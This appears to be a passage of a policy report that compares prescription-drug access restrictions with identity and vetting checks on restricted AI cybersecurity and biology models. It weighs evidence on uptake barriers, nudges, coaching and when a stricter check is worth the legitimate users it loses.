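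Clinicians can be just as reluctant. *Barriers to Buprenorphine Prescribing for Opioid Use Disorder Among Louisiana Family Physicians* reports a survey of 65 family doctors, 48 of whom did not prescribe the drug. Of those 48, 54% worried about attracting drug users or disruptive patients, half said they lacked the time, and half had no specialist to help with difficult cases. The sample is tiny, but some clinicians in Jones and colleagues' survey also cited the lack of a specialist to consult, and others said their colleagues or institution resisted.

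Support for clinicians seems to have increased prescribing more than removing the waiver did. Starting in 2017, a group at the University of Michigan offered free consultations and training, county by county. The numbers of prescribers and patients rose sharply soon after the service reached a county, but did not rise in counties still waiting for it.

A patient with a prescription still needs a pharmacy that will fill it. USC Mann School's *Despite Relaxed Prescribing Rules, Opioid Addiction Treatment Still Hard to Find* reports that 39% of pharmacies carried buprenorphine in 2023, up from 33% in 2017. The share was 46% in white neighbourhoods, 18% in Black ones and 17% in Latino ones. Some pharmacies refuse to stock the drug because they fear their orders will draw the DEA's attention, and suppliers sometimes delay shipments for the same reason. Guy and colleagues put availability much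 higher, at 72% of urban and 80% of rural pharmacies in 2025. Both estimates use the same company's prescription data, and it is not clear why they differ so much, but in both, many pharmacies lack the drug.

Insurance can also keep patients from getting a prescribed drug. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Abandonment of Prescribed Buprenorphine for Opioid Use Disorder, 2020-2024*, followed 1,428 insured adults who had received a first prescription. The share who did not get the drug within 30 days rose from 19% in 2020 to 37% in 2024. Those who went without had an average pharmacy deductible (the amount a patient pays before insurance starts) of $484, compared with $296 for the others. The patients' average age was 57, so they may not represent younger patients. The records also do not show whether a patient never turned up or the insurer refused to pay.

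Some states have removed another barrier by banning prior authorisation, in which the insurer must approve a prescription before paying for it. *Banning prior authorization for buprenorphine has not kept more patients in treatment* (2026) reports on 23,000 patients in 19 states. Fewer than one in three stayed on the drug for six months, and the bans did not change that share. The study measured how long people stayed in treatment, so the bans might still have helped some people start it.

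### Mifepristone in Canada

Mifepristone, which patients take with a second drug to end an early pregnancy, reached the Canadian market in January 2017. According to *What motivates primary care providers to prescribe mifepristone medication abortion?*, Health Canada, the regulator, first required prescribers and pharmacists to train and register, and only doctors could dispense the pills. It had lifted those restrictions by November 7, 2017, so any doctor or nurse practitioner could prescribe the drug and any pharmacist could dispense it.

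Laura Schummers and colleagues examined the records of nearly 315,000 abortions in Ontario. The percentages in the table are shares of all abortions, including surgical ones.

| | Before mifepristone, 2012–2016 | With restrictions, January–November 2017 | Without restrictions, November 2017–March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortions by medication | 2.2% | 8.3% | 31.4% |
| Severe events, such as a transfusion or intensive care | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
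| Complications, such as infection or heavy bleeding | 0.74% | 0.67% | 0.69% |
| A further procedure to complete the abortion | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Pregnancy continued to birth | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

Medication abortion became far more common, while severe events and complications hardly changed. More abortions failed or needed a further procedure, as expected when more patients take pills instead of having surgery. The abortion rate fell from 11.9 to 11.3 per 1,000 women of reproductive age, but it would have fallen by about 1.2 more if the earlier trend had continued.

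Harm to a small group of medication patients could barely change the rate for all abortions. But even if all 29 severe events in the unrestricted period had happened to the 26,434 patients who took medication, only about 0.11% of those patients would have been affected, so the drug was very safe under an ordinary prescription.

The evidence that the restrictions suppressed use is weaker. Schummers and colleagues mainly compare a period without mifepristone to one with unrestricted mifepristone, so their result combines the effect of lifting the rules with the effect of the drug becoming available. The restricted period was also the drug's first ten months on the market, when its use would probably have been growing anyway. LSHTM, the London university where one of the researchers works, notes that the prescription database missed some patients until August 2017, so the 8.3% may be too low.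 Canadian governments were also making the drug free during these years, according to *The role of doulas in abortion care in Canada*.

The restrictions probably mattered a good deal, because few other obstacles remained. Abortion was already publicly funded and patients could refer themselves, but the clinics were mostly in cities. For a woman far from a city, the main remaining obstacle was the journey, and a family doctor who could prescribe pills removed it. A doctor who had to take a course and join a register first might not have bothered for a few patients a year.

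### Naloxone, from prescription to open shelf

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose, and a bystander can give it as a nasal spray. American regulators relaxed the restrictions on it in stages. At first each buyer needed a prescription. Most states then issued standing orders, which let pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription, and in March 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a nasal spray for over-the-counter sale.

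The standing orders left large gaps in access. *Availability of Naloxone in Retail Pharmacies Following Introduction of Over-the-Counter Status* (Eldridge, Kline and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of studies that found that about 63% of pharmacies stocked naloxone and that it cost $120 to $150 on average. Pharmacists and the public were often confused about the rules, which varied by state, and some people who asked for naloxone felt stigmatised.

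For *Naloxone Availability and Cost After Transition to an Over-the-Counter Product* (2024), Marley, Annis and colleagues called 192 North Carolina pharmacies while posing as customers. The share offering naloxone the same day without a prescription rose from 42.2% before over-the-counter sale to 57.8% after, and the average price fell from $90.93 to $62.67. Out-of-pocket prices had been falling nationally since 2018, so the change in status may explain only part of the drop, but the price increase some had feared did not happen.

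Eldridge and colleagues used the same method across the country in early 2024, reaching 1,108 pharmacies. About 61% offered naloxone that day without a prescription, at an average of $52. Of the pharmacies where it was available, 58% kept it at the pharmacy counter, so a buyer who feared being judged still had to ask for it. Of those that had it in stock, about a fifth told callers they needed a prescription, months after the first over-the-counter product had gone on sale. People can evidently keep applying a rule after its repeal if they don't hear about the change or prefer the old way.

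Access to naloxone still depends on where people live and shop. Independent pharmacies were far less likely than large chains to offer it, and pharmacies in areas with more white residents were more likely to offer it. In Connecticut, only about a fifth of pharmacies had a sign about naloxone, and every sign was in English, according to *Community-Originated Research to Identify Access Gaps in Over-the-Counter Naloxone Availability*.

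Lifting the prescription requirement can make a drug more expensive for some people, because an insured patient may pay little for a prescription but full price over the counter. *Naloxone Accessibility Under the State Standing Order Across Mississippi* identifies this risk in Mississippi, which has the country's highest poverty rate and many uninsured people.

Sales figures are scarce. Eldridge and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio, in which only two stores per 100,000 people were selling over-the-counter naloxone. That suggests a slow start, but the drug also reaches people through community programmes, which a count of stores would miss. There is better evidence that over-the-counter status made naloxone cheaper and somewhat easier to find for people paying cash.

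### The clozapine registry

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment. Between 20% and 30% of people with schizophrenia may need it, but fewer than 10% of American patients generally receive it, according to *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026).

Clozapine can cause a collapse in white blood cells that leaves patients open to infection. Eight patients in Finland died this way in the 1970s, soon after the drug went on sale there. The United States approved it in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests, which eventually became weekly for six months, fortnightly for another six, and then monthly for as long as treatment lasted. From 2015 a single national registry enforced the testing. Prescribers and pharmacies had to be certified, each patient had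 to be enrolled, and the pharmacy had to verify a blood result before dispensing the drug.

The registry itself could cause harm by interrupting treatment. *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* recounts an FDA hearing in November 2024 at which clinicians, patients and carers described delays that had led to worse symptoms, hospital stays and, in some cases, suicide attempts. The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 to end the registry. In February 2025 the FDA said it no longer expected anyone to take part, and it formally removed the registry on June 13. The risk to blood cells remained, according to the FDA (2025), but the registry was no longer necessary and might prevent access to treatment.

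The lifelong monthly tests had long been hard to justify. The danger is highest in the first month and minimal after a year, according to *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*. In one large group of patients, testing every three months after the first year was no riskier than testing every month. The FDA still recommends the old schedule, but clinicians and patients now decide whether to follow it.

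Preusch and colleagues published the first study of clozapine prescribing after the policy changed, using the records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The rate of new prescriptions did not jump immediately, but it climbed steadily to 26 per 10,000 patients per month by April 2026, compared with an average of about 10 before the change. The share of patients taking clozapine rose only from 6% to 7%.

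The rate rose even though the average number of people starting clozapine each month fell from 154 to 140, because the number of patients in the database who could have started fell by roughly 40%. If the patients who left the records were mostly people who seldom saw a doctor, the rate would rise even if doctors prescribed as before. A real increase is still possible, but confirming it will require data from a more stable group of patients.

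Even before the registry ended, there was reason to doubt that it alone limited clozapine use. Use among Medicare patients varied as much as ninefold between states, although every state had the same registry. In a survey of 155 psychiatric nurses who can prescribe, only 20.5% said they were likely to prescribe clozapine now that the registry had ended. Some prescribers are still afraid of the drug, and patients still have to get weekly blood tests.

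### Did iPLEDGE prevent pregnancies?

Regulators tightened restrictions on isotretinoin, which treats severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. The FDA judged that an earlier programme, SMART, had achieved too little, and iPLEDGE replaced it in 2006. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* describes the new programme's requirements. Prescribers, pharmacies, wholesalers and patients, including men, all had to register in one database. A woman needed two negative pregnancy tests before starting the drug and another every month. Each month she also had to enter her two forms of contraception, which had to match what her doctor had entered.

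Pregnancies continued to occur. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* counts more than 4,600 reports of them between 2006 and 2017, with a yearly rate of 0.65% at first and 0.3–0.5% later.

Reviews disagree about whether iPLEDGE did better than SMART. The same paper says that iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce the number of exposed pregnancies. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* says that the risk fell significantly, citing a study of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider. That study covered 9,912 courses of treatment and found 29 exposed pregnancies under the two programmes together. With so few pregnancies, only a large improvement could be distinguished from chance. If each programme had supplied half of the courses, there would have had to be about 21 pregnancies under SMART and 8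 under iPLEDGE.

Other countries offer a rough comparison. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* reports that Canada's isotretinoin programme asks for written consent, two pregnancy tests before treatment and two forms of contraception, but is voluntary. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* gives rates for the comparison.

| Country | Years | Exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users |
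|---|---|---|
| United States | 1997–2017 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Canada (four provinces) | 1996–2011 | 3.1–6.2 |
| Germany | Not given | 3.5–6.7 |
| France | 1987–2011 | 0.32–0.95 |

On these figures, the strictest programme did no better than a voluntary one. But the Canadian figure comes from health records, while the American figure comes from reports that people chose to send to the FDA, which probably miss many cases. The true American rate could therefore be higher than Canada's, which would make iPLEDGE look worse. The American figure also averages nine years before iPLEDGE with the years after, so the rate could have fallen after 2006 without the average showing it.

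Isotretinoin prescriptions declined after the programme began. Some of the patients who went without the drug may have had milder acne, but nobody seems to have checked. Contraceptive use among patients rose slightly at first but did not change significantly over a longer period, which may be the programme's main weakness. The programme can verify a pregnancy test and compare two database entries, but it cannot observe whether a patient takes her pill. The attestations that AI companies collect have the same limit.

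### Where the gate mattered most

The table gives a judgement on each of the five medicines.

| Medicine | Did the gate hold back use? | Did it add safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Mifepristone | Probably a lot, since patients and funding were already there | Very little |
| Naloxone | Somewhat, along with price, stock and stigma | Probably very little |
| Clozapine | Somewhat at most, on early evidence | The blood tests do early in treatment, but the registry's own contribution is doubtful |
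| Buprenorphine | It held back prescribers much more than patients | Unknown, as these studies measured use rather than misuse |
| Isotretinoin | Somewhat, since prescriptions fell when it became stricter | Little beyond what the looser programme achieved |

Mifepristone in Canada differs from buprenorphine in the United States mainly in the barriers patients faced after restrictions were lifted. A Canadian who wanted an abortion was already looking for a provider, and the state paid. An American with an addiction might still have had to find a willing doctor, a pharmacy with stock and the money for a deductible, and might not have been looking for treatment at all. Lifting restrictions fixed the weakest step in the uptake chain in Canada, but left other weak steps in place in the United States.

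AI access could resemble either case. A penetration-testing firm that already wants the model and has staff to run it is like the Canadian patient, so a faster review would probably increase its use. The water company with two IT staff is more like the buprenorphine patient. Waiving its application would reduce paperwork, but someone would still have to run the tool and fix the problems it found.

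All of these comparisons are weakened by other changes that happened at the same time. The X-waiver ended nationwide at once, so no state could serve as a comparison. The Michigan consultation service is more convincing evidence because it reached some counties before others.

A comparison over a year or two can also miss a slow effect. Doctors who trained while buprenorphine needed a waiver may never have learned to use it, and their clinics may never have hired the staff to support it. Some of the harm from a restriction can therefore remain after it is lifted, and little change in the first year does not prove that the waiver was harmless. An AI company that loosens its rules after several years may likewise find that defenders have settled on other tools.

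The safety results are the hardest to apply to AI, because most of these restrictions are meant to prevent accidents. A doctor who prescribes clozapine wants to catch a falling white cell count, and most women on isotretinoin want to avoid pregnancy, so they have good reason to be careful even without a registry. An attacker would exploit a looser check as soon as he noticed it. Canada's steady complication rate is good evidence that doctors can prescribe mifepristone safely without a special course, but it doesn't show that an AI company could safely drop its identity checks.

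The controls on buprenorphine are a closer comparison, because they are partly meant to stop people from selling or misusing the drug. Pharmacies turned away legitimate patients because a flagged order could bring an investigation, while an unfilled prescription usually had little consequence for them. A security vendor that could lose its access to an AI model over one bad customer would have a similar reason to refuse small or unfamiliar clients, and the AI company would have no record of the clients turned away.

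## Which measures raise uptake without weakening the check?

A company doesn't have to loosen its checks to get more defenders to use its restricted models, because some barriers have little to do with proving identity. Defenders may not know the tier exists, or may have nobody to do the paperwork or run the tool. Remedies range from reminders, which leave nearly all the work to the user, to having a security firm run the model for a customer, which leaves the customer almost none.

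### Information and reminders

The cheapest measure is to tell people that they qualify. Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues tested this in *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (2022), using six randomised trials that covered roughly a million households in California. Households in the treatment groups got letters or text messages urging them to file a tax return and claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. A single parent with two children and earnings of about $7,000 could receive as much as $5,500 from the federal and state credits combined.

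The researchers wrote versions of the message to address different costs. Some stated how much money the household could expect (a learning cost), and some gave the address of the nearest free tax help (a compliance cost). Others came from the state tax agency in a formal layout, so that people would not mistake an offer of free money for a scam (a psychological cost). No version raised filing or claiming. The three largest trials rule out an increase of half a percentage point or more.

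People did read the messages, and about 10% of the texts in one trial led to a visit to the linked website. Letters from the tax agency led to 3.2 visits per 100 letters, compared with 1.0 for letters from a non-profit, but they led to no more tax returns. An AI company that judged a campaign by visits to its application page could therefore wrongly conclude that it had worked.

Linos and colleagues suspect that filing a return was too big a task for a message to prompt. Several earlier successes involved people who had already dealt with the government, such as taxpayers who had filed a return and needed to complete one more form. The Pennsylvania food stamp letters, which did raise enrolment, went to people already on Medicaid. Some Californians may also have had little to gain, since a quarter of those who did not file qualified for $300 or less.

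Such messages are usually less effective than trials in academic journals suggest. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", which test small changes in how an organisation presents a choice. The trials covered 23 million people and raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Selective publication accounted for about 70% of the difference, and small trials made it worse because they produce more striking results by chance. A gain of 1.4 points can still justify a message that costs almost nothing.

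An AI company could tell users about its higher access tier whenever the model refuses a request that the tier would allow. A programmer whose request has just been refused knows what she would gain from the tier, so she resembles the taxpayer with one more form to complete. OpenAI's React example showed that refusals do not always mention the scheme. Mentioning it each time would tell an attacker nothing he couldn't find on the company's website. But it would not shorten the application, so it would do little for a utility that already knows about the tier and has no time to apply.

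### Defaults

A default determines what happens when a person does nothing. In a 2010 trial led by Gretchen Chapman, staff at Rutgers University received emails about free flu vaccinations. According to Nudge Lebanon, one group got a link for booking an appointment, while the other got an appointment with the day, time and place already set. Each group had 239 people. *Default clinic appointments promote influenza vaccination uptake without a displacement effect* (Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that 45% of those with a booked appointment got vaccinated, compared with 33% of those who had to book their own.

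They tested the idea again with 886 patients of a medical practice in New Jersey. The practice vaccinated 27% of the patients with booked appointments, compared with 18% of those it only invited to book and 17% of those who got no letter. A survey found no sign that the booked appointments had merely replaced vaccinations elsewhere, but only about a third of the patients answered it. The main drawback was wasted appointments, as 71% of the booked patients who did not cancel failed to turn up.

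An AI company can't copy this directly because, unlike a flu clinic, it has to keep impostors out, and approving people by default would remove that check. It can still change the defaults for the steps around the check. For Enterprise customers, Anthropic could prepare the custom role for the people named in the application, so that the administrator only has to confirm it. If the same share of people ignored their access as missed their flu appointments, most of the new accounts would sit idle and give thieves more logins to steal. Ending access after a month without use would limit that risk.

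The company could also fill in part of a water utility's application itself, using public records of the utility's name, address and registration number. It would have to send the form to the utility's registered address, since a pre-filled form on a public website would give an impostor the right answers. The flu trials suggest this could help, but they do not show how many utilities would finish the form.

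### Help with the form

Someone else can also fill in most of the application. Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012) tested this with H&R Block, an American chain of tax preparers. After completing a family's tax return, the preparer used the same figures to fill in much of the form for federal student aid. Other families received only an estimate of the aid available and encouragement to apply, which had little effect.

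J-PAL's *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* puts the cost of the programme at about $88 per participant. For students still dependent on their parents, this came to $1,100 for each additional student who enrolled in college, which implies that the help led about eight in every 100 of them to enrol. For students who supported themselves, the cost was $5,833 per additional enrolment, which implies only 1.5 in 100.

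The families were already sitting with someone who had most of the figures they needed. The letters in California only told people where to find free help, and people still had to take their documents there. An AI company might therefore do better to work with whoever already holds an applicant's records than to open a helpline. For a small utility, that could be its cloud provider or the contractor who maintains its computers.

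Helping applicants fill in the form need not weaken the check, because the company can require the same evidence no matter who fills it in. But a contractor paid for each successful application would have a reason to invent answers. The applicant should still complete the identity check in person and confirm the statements about its security.

### Coaching for water utilities

*Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) cites a finding that water utilities with a human coach were three times more likely to complete a security programme than those working alone. The Cyber Readiness Institute ran the pilot behind this finding, and Microsoft sponsored it. One person at each utility met regularly with a free coach, studied passwords, software updates, phishing and safe file storage, then wrote a plan for responding to an attack. Of 113 utilities that expressed interest, 72 started and 43 finished.

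Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* gives completion rates of 76.7% with a coach and 23.3% without. These rates cannot be right. Of the 72 utilities, 60 had a coach, and 76.7% of 60 is 46, but only 43 utilities finished in total. The two percentages add up to 100 and match 33 and 10 out of 43, so they are probably the shares of finishers with and without a coach. In that case, 55% of coached utilities finished (33 of 60), compared with 83% of uncoached utilities (10 of 12), which is the opposite of the published finding.

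That would not show that coaching does harm, because the 12 utilities chose to work alone, perhaps because they had more skill or time. In a separate comparison, the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report* found that 72% of participants finished in one pilot with coaches, compared with 11% and 41% in two pilots without them. Those pilots may have differed in other ways. One participant said she finished only because she felt accountable to her coach, so coaching plausibly helps some people, but the size of the effect is unknown.

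The pilot is more informative about what stops people. Of the 57 participants who answered a survey about why they might not act on the training, 26 cited a lack of security staff and 24 a lack of money. The course was supposed to take an hour a week for about six weeks, but most utilities needed much longer. Calls to more than 1,100 utilities led only a handful to start. More than half of the utilities recruited through industry associations finished, compared with a third of those recruited in other ways. Association members may already have been keener, but outreach through a trusted association is still a better option to try than cold calls from an AI company.

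A small design mistake also seems to have prevented some completions. By September 2024, seven utilities had finished at least 84% of the course but not all of it. The Institute found that people were stopping at a lesson headed "Congratulations" at the start of the last module, and it decided to move the lesson to the end. An AI company risks the same mistake if it sends an approval email before an administrator has turned on access.

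Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) announced that the programme is now permanent. New York State counts it as four hours of the continuing education that wastewater operators need to renew their licences. Operators have to complete those hours anyway, so the credit helps them fit security training into an already full schedule.

### Delivery through others

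Some organisations have no staff to coach. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who both worked on the IAPS paper that introduced differential access, argue that access to a model is of little use to such organisations without staff, money and tools suited to their work. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which protects people temporarily but leaves them exposed unless a good vaccine reaches them before it ends. In cybersecurity, that protection ends when attackers get comparable models. They want governments to lead a three-part effort.

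Triage means deciding whom to help first. A government could start with the services whose failure would do the most harm, such as water and power, or with suppliers that reach many customers. Translation means turning a general model into a tool that a particular kind of organisation can use. Engineers might test a tool for water plants on a digital twin, a software replica of the plant's controls, so that an error would not stop real pumps. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is investing more than $40 million in automated tools that find and patch software flaws in hospitals. Distribution means getting the tool into use, for example by placing engineers inside the organisations that need it.

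Ee and Kraprayoon support this with analogies rather than a trial, and do not estimate the whole programme's cost. But their diagnosis fits the evidence. The water utilities were short of staff, and open-source maintainers have received far more reports of flaws than they can fix. Embedded engineers would address the shortage directly, though they would have to come from the small pool of skilled people that banks and technology firms also hire from.

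Managed security services share those people among more organisations. A specialist firm monitors many customers' systems and deals with attacks for a fee, so only the firm has to pass the AI company's check. OpenAI and Anthropic already provide access this way through their security partners. For organisations that cannot pay, Cleaveland points to university clinics, volunteer corps in Wisconsin, Maryland and Ohio, and regional security centres in states such as Arizona and Texas. Cleaveland proposes that AI companies give shared centres early access to defensive models. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* suggests that the government could also run AI defence services itself, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA already does with some conventional services.

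An AI company can check one centre far more thoroughly than it could check each of a thousand small utilities. But a criminal who got into the centre could reach all of its clients, and a clinic staffed by students has new people to vet every year. The centre should therefore give each volunteer access only to the clients they are helping, and the AI company should be able to see which client each request concerns.

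### A model of subsidised defenders

If support is scarce, it matters how many defenders need it before others follow. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, study this with a game-theory model of 100 defenders. Each defender chooses between strong, expensive AI defence and a weak, cheap alternative, while attackers choose whether to attack. Defenders tend to copy whoever is doing better. The chance that a weak defender copies a strong one is

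1 / (1 + e^(−β(S − W)))

where S and W are the payoffs from strong and weak defence, and β is how much payoffs influence the choice. If the payoffs are equal, the chance is 50%.

In the main example, strong defence stops 82% of attacks and costs 0.41 units, while weak defence stops 75% and costs 0.20. After costs and losses, a defender under attack gets about 0.165 from strong defence and 0.188 from weak defence, so weak defence spreads. The researchers then add a few committed defenders, such as government agencies, that always choose strong defence and receive a subsidy for its full cost. Each one raises the average payoff from strong defence by 0.0041. Six of them raise it by about 0.025, just enough to close the gap of 0.022, and strong defence begins to replace weak defence.

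Bashir and colleagues also ran 10,000 versions of the game with random values for the costs, benefits and other conditions. The table gives the averages.

| Committed defenders | Frequency of strong defence | Rate of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 13.4% |
| Six, without a subsidy | 81% | 10.8% |
| Six, with a subsidy | 99.8% | 8.8% |
| All 100, without a subsidy | 100% | 9.1% |

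Subsidising six defenders reduced successful attacks by about 34%. But this result depends on the doubtful assumption that unsubsidised defenders will copy strong defence because its average payoff looks good, even though that average includes subsidies they won't receive. A real water company would notice that it had to pay for a tool its neighbour got free.

The simulated subsidy also covers the whole cost of strong defence, while the AI companies' credits pay for using an AI model but not for the person who runs it. The simulated attackers never change their methods or pose as defenders, so the simulation cannot test whether a subsidy would attract impostors. Its results are a reason to try supporting a few prominent defenders first, but not to expect the other 94 to follow.

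### Changes to the gate itself

A company can also reorganise its checks so that honest applicants do less work for the same level of proof. Five changes look promising. Companies already use parts of most of them, but their effect on uptake appears to be untested.

| Change | Examples already in use | New way in for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One application for all tiers | Anthropic considers an applicant for a lower tier if the higher one takes time | None, if each tier keeps its own requirements |
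| Provisional access during review | Anthropic grants the lower tier while the applicant waits | A serious one, if it covers the tier still under review |
| Reusable credentials | Anthropic accepts testing accreditations and FIRST membership | One stolen or forged credential works in several places |
| Vouching by institutions | OpenAI relies on organisations' attestations in biology | Forged letters, careless sponsors and dishonest employees |
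| Help with security controls | OpenAI offers training and technical support to infrastructure operators | A dishonest helper learns where the applicant is weak |

A single application would help most where companies still ask for the same facts twice. An organisation with access to Daybreak Blue has to seek separate approval for Red, and a testing firm needs a second Anthropic application before it can work for clients. The form should show the harder questions only to people who want the higher tiers, so that a volunteer who needs the lowest tier doesn't have to answer questions meant for penetration testers.

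Provisional access to a higher tier is much riskier. In the earlier example, a better check left the attacker with a 3% chance of gaining $60,000, too little to justify his $2,000 costs. Suppose a false application now gets him two weeks of access worth $15,000, even if the company rejects him at the end. His expected gain rises to 0.03 × $60,000 + 0.97 × $15,000, or $16,350, so he applies. Restricting him to his own systems would not help much, because an exploit he develops on his own server may work on someone else's. Anthropic avoids this problem by granting only a tier for which the applicant has already qualified. This does little for a penetration-testing firm, however, which would gain more from a faster review.

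Reusable credentials could spare a firm from proving its identity and professional standing to each AI company separately. Such repetition can create a lot of work, as it did for the Treehouse cancer researchers, who had to keep up with separate agreements and renewal dates. A shared credential should prove only facts that are the same for every company, such as a firm's registration, and leave each company to judge the proposed use. Tying the credential to a physical key would make it harder to steal. As with shared lists of expelled users, companies would also need a way to correct mistakes quickly.

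Vouching could help people who lack formal credentials but are well known to someone who has them. A state water association, for instance, could confirm that a two-person utility exists and that the applicant works there. The company should contact the association through details it finds itself, because an applicant can forge a letterhead, as Larry Wayne Harris did to obtain plague bacteria. It also has to decide how to penalise a sponsor who vouches for the wrong person. Without a penalty, a sponsor may approve anyone, but too harsh a penalty may lead sponsors to reject everyone they don't already know, as universities might. Suspending a careless sponsor's right to vouch would be milder than the indemnity OpenAI demands from organisations in biology.

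Help with security controls is the safest of the five measures because it lets more applicants meet the requirement without lowering it. A utility that adds phishing-resistant logins to qualify for Defense Access also becomes harder to attack, even if Anthropic rejects its application. The Cyber Readiness Institute's course already covers multi-factor authentication, so its coaches could help with part of this work. They would need permission to change the utility's settings as well as give advice, so the utility would have good reason to check who they are.

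## When is a stricter check worth the legitimate use it loses?

However easy a company makes its application, it still has to decide how much proof to demand. Demanding more proof stops some misusers but also loses some legitimate users. A stricter check is worth having if

M × h × a > N × v × r

M is the number of misusers who try to get access in a year, h is the harm each would do with the tool, and a is the fall in the share of misusers who succeed. N is the number of legitimate users, v is the value of access for each of them, and r is the fall in the share of legitimate users the tool reaches. People who give up count toward r, and v should include benefits to others, such as the companies that run a volunteer's software.

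The table applies this to a tool for hacking and a tool for working with pathogens. All the figures are invented.

| | Cyber tool | Pathogen tool |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers who try each year (M) | 200 | 5 |
| Harm per misuser (h) | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| Share of misusers admitted | Falls from 10% to 4% | Falls from 10% to 4% |
| **Harm prevented** | **$6 million** | **$300 million** |
| Legitimate users (N) | 24,000 | 2,000 |
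| Value per legitimate user (v) | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Share of legitimate users reached | Falls from 40% to 30% | Falls from 40% to 20% |
| **Value lost** | **$12 million** | **$20 million** |
| Worth it? | No | Yes |

### The harm per misuser

The stricter cyber check keeps out 12 misusers a year but loses 2,400 legitimate users, and costs twice as much as the harm it prevents. It would break even if each misuser did $1 million of harm. Help with sorting security alerts falls below that threshold because it adds little to a criminal's abilities, while an attack on a power grid could do far more than $1 million of damage. This is a good reason to have tiers, with an easy check for everyday defence and a strict one for attack tools.

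The pathogen check keeps out about one misuser every three years and prevents 15 times as much harm as it costs. This estimate assumes that each misuser has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, for an expected harm of $1 billion per misuser. The check would break even if that chance were about one in 15,000. If it were one in 100,000, the check would prevent only $3 million of expected harm a year and cost $20 million.

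Nobody has the data to tell these odds apart, so the case for strict biology checks depends on a judgement about a very rare event. Caution still seems reasonable, because nobody can undo a pandemic, while a company can relax a check that proves too strict and let the research resume.

Cyber and biology also differ in how much a defender gains from knowing about a weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers, and much of their reasoning applies to access too. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Some viruses, by contrast, are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine.

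Some physical systems are like HIV in this respect. In 2003 a researcher published how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. A water plant that can't shut down to install a patch has a similar problem, so even in cybersecurity the value of finding a flaw depends on who has to fix it.

### Which legitimate users drop out

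An average value per user can leave out most of the cost. Suppose that 10% of the 24,000 legitimate users of the cyber tool work for poorly defended organisations and would each produce $32,000 of value with it, while the rest would each produce $2,000. The average is still $5,000. The table shows what the stricter check costs for three different mixes of these two groups among the 2,400 users it loses.

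| Who drops out | Value lost | Worth it, if the check prevents $6 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Only users from well-defended organisations | $4.8 million | Yes |
| The same mix as among all users | $12 million | No |
| Half from poorly defended organisations | $40.8 million | No |

The loss from the same check varies more than eightfold. Who a check screens out can therefore matter more than how many people it screens out. The theory of ordeals predicts that a hurdle will screen out people with little to gain, but it may instead screen out those who need the tool most. A company that knows only its total number of users can't tell which row applies to it.

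The $32,000 figure also holds only if a poorly defended organisation can use the tool. An organisation without staff to run it and repair what it finds may get close to zero value from it, and a looser check would then gain little.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

A stricter check doesn't always keep out more misusers. If an attacker can forge the extra document it requires, the check loses legitimate users without improving safety. The iPLEDGE programme for isotretinoin may have come close to this, since it added many steps but little clear safety benefit over the looser programme before it.

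Turning an attacker away also prevents less harm if he can use something else. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where the attacker would get the knowledge anyway. If a rejected attacker could do $400,000 of damage with a freely available model, and the gated tool would let him do only $100,000 more, the stricter cyber check prevents $1.2 million of harm instead of $6 million.

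Shevlane and Dafoe expect published research to help people in the middle range of skill most, because they can apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. An access check should likewise matter most for attackers who can use a strong model but have no good substitute. It makes little difference for a government with its own model, or for someone too unskilled to carry out an attack with any model.

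They also warn researchers against justifying publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes, so they suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow. This is a fair objection to an AI company that loosens its checks because it expects a rival to do so. The objection is weaker once an equally capable open-weight model is available, because attackers then have a substitute.

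### How far behind open models are

In October 2026, the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that it performed about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Their research group, Epoch AI, combines the results of several cyber tests into one score.

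Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate in the summer with an earlier model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on 70 short tasks. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched one released almost seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

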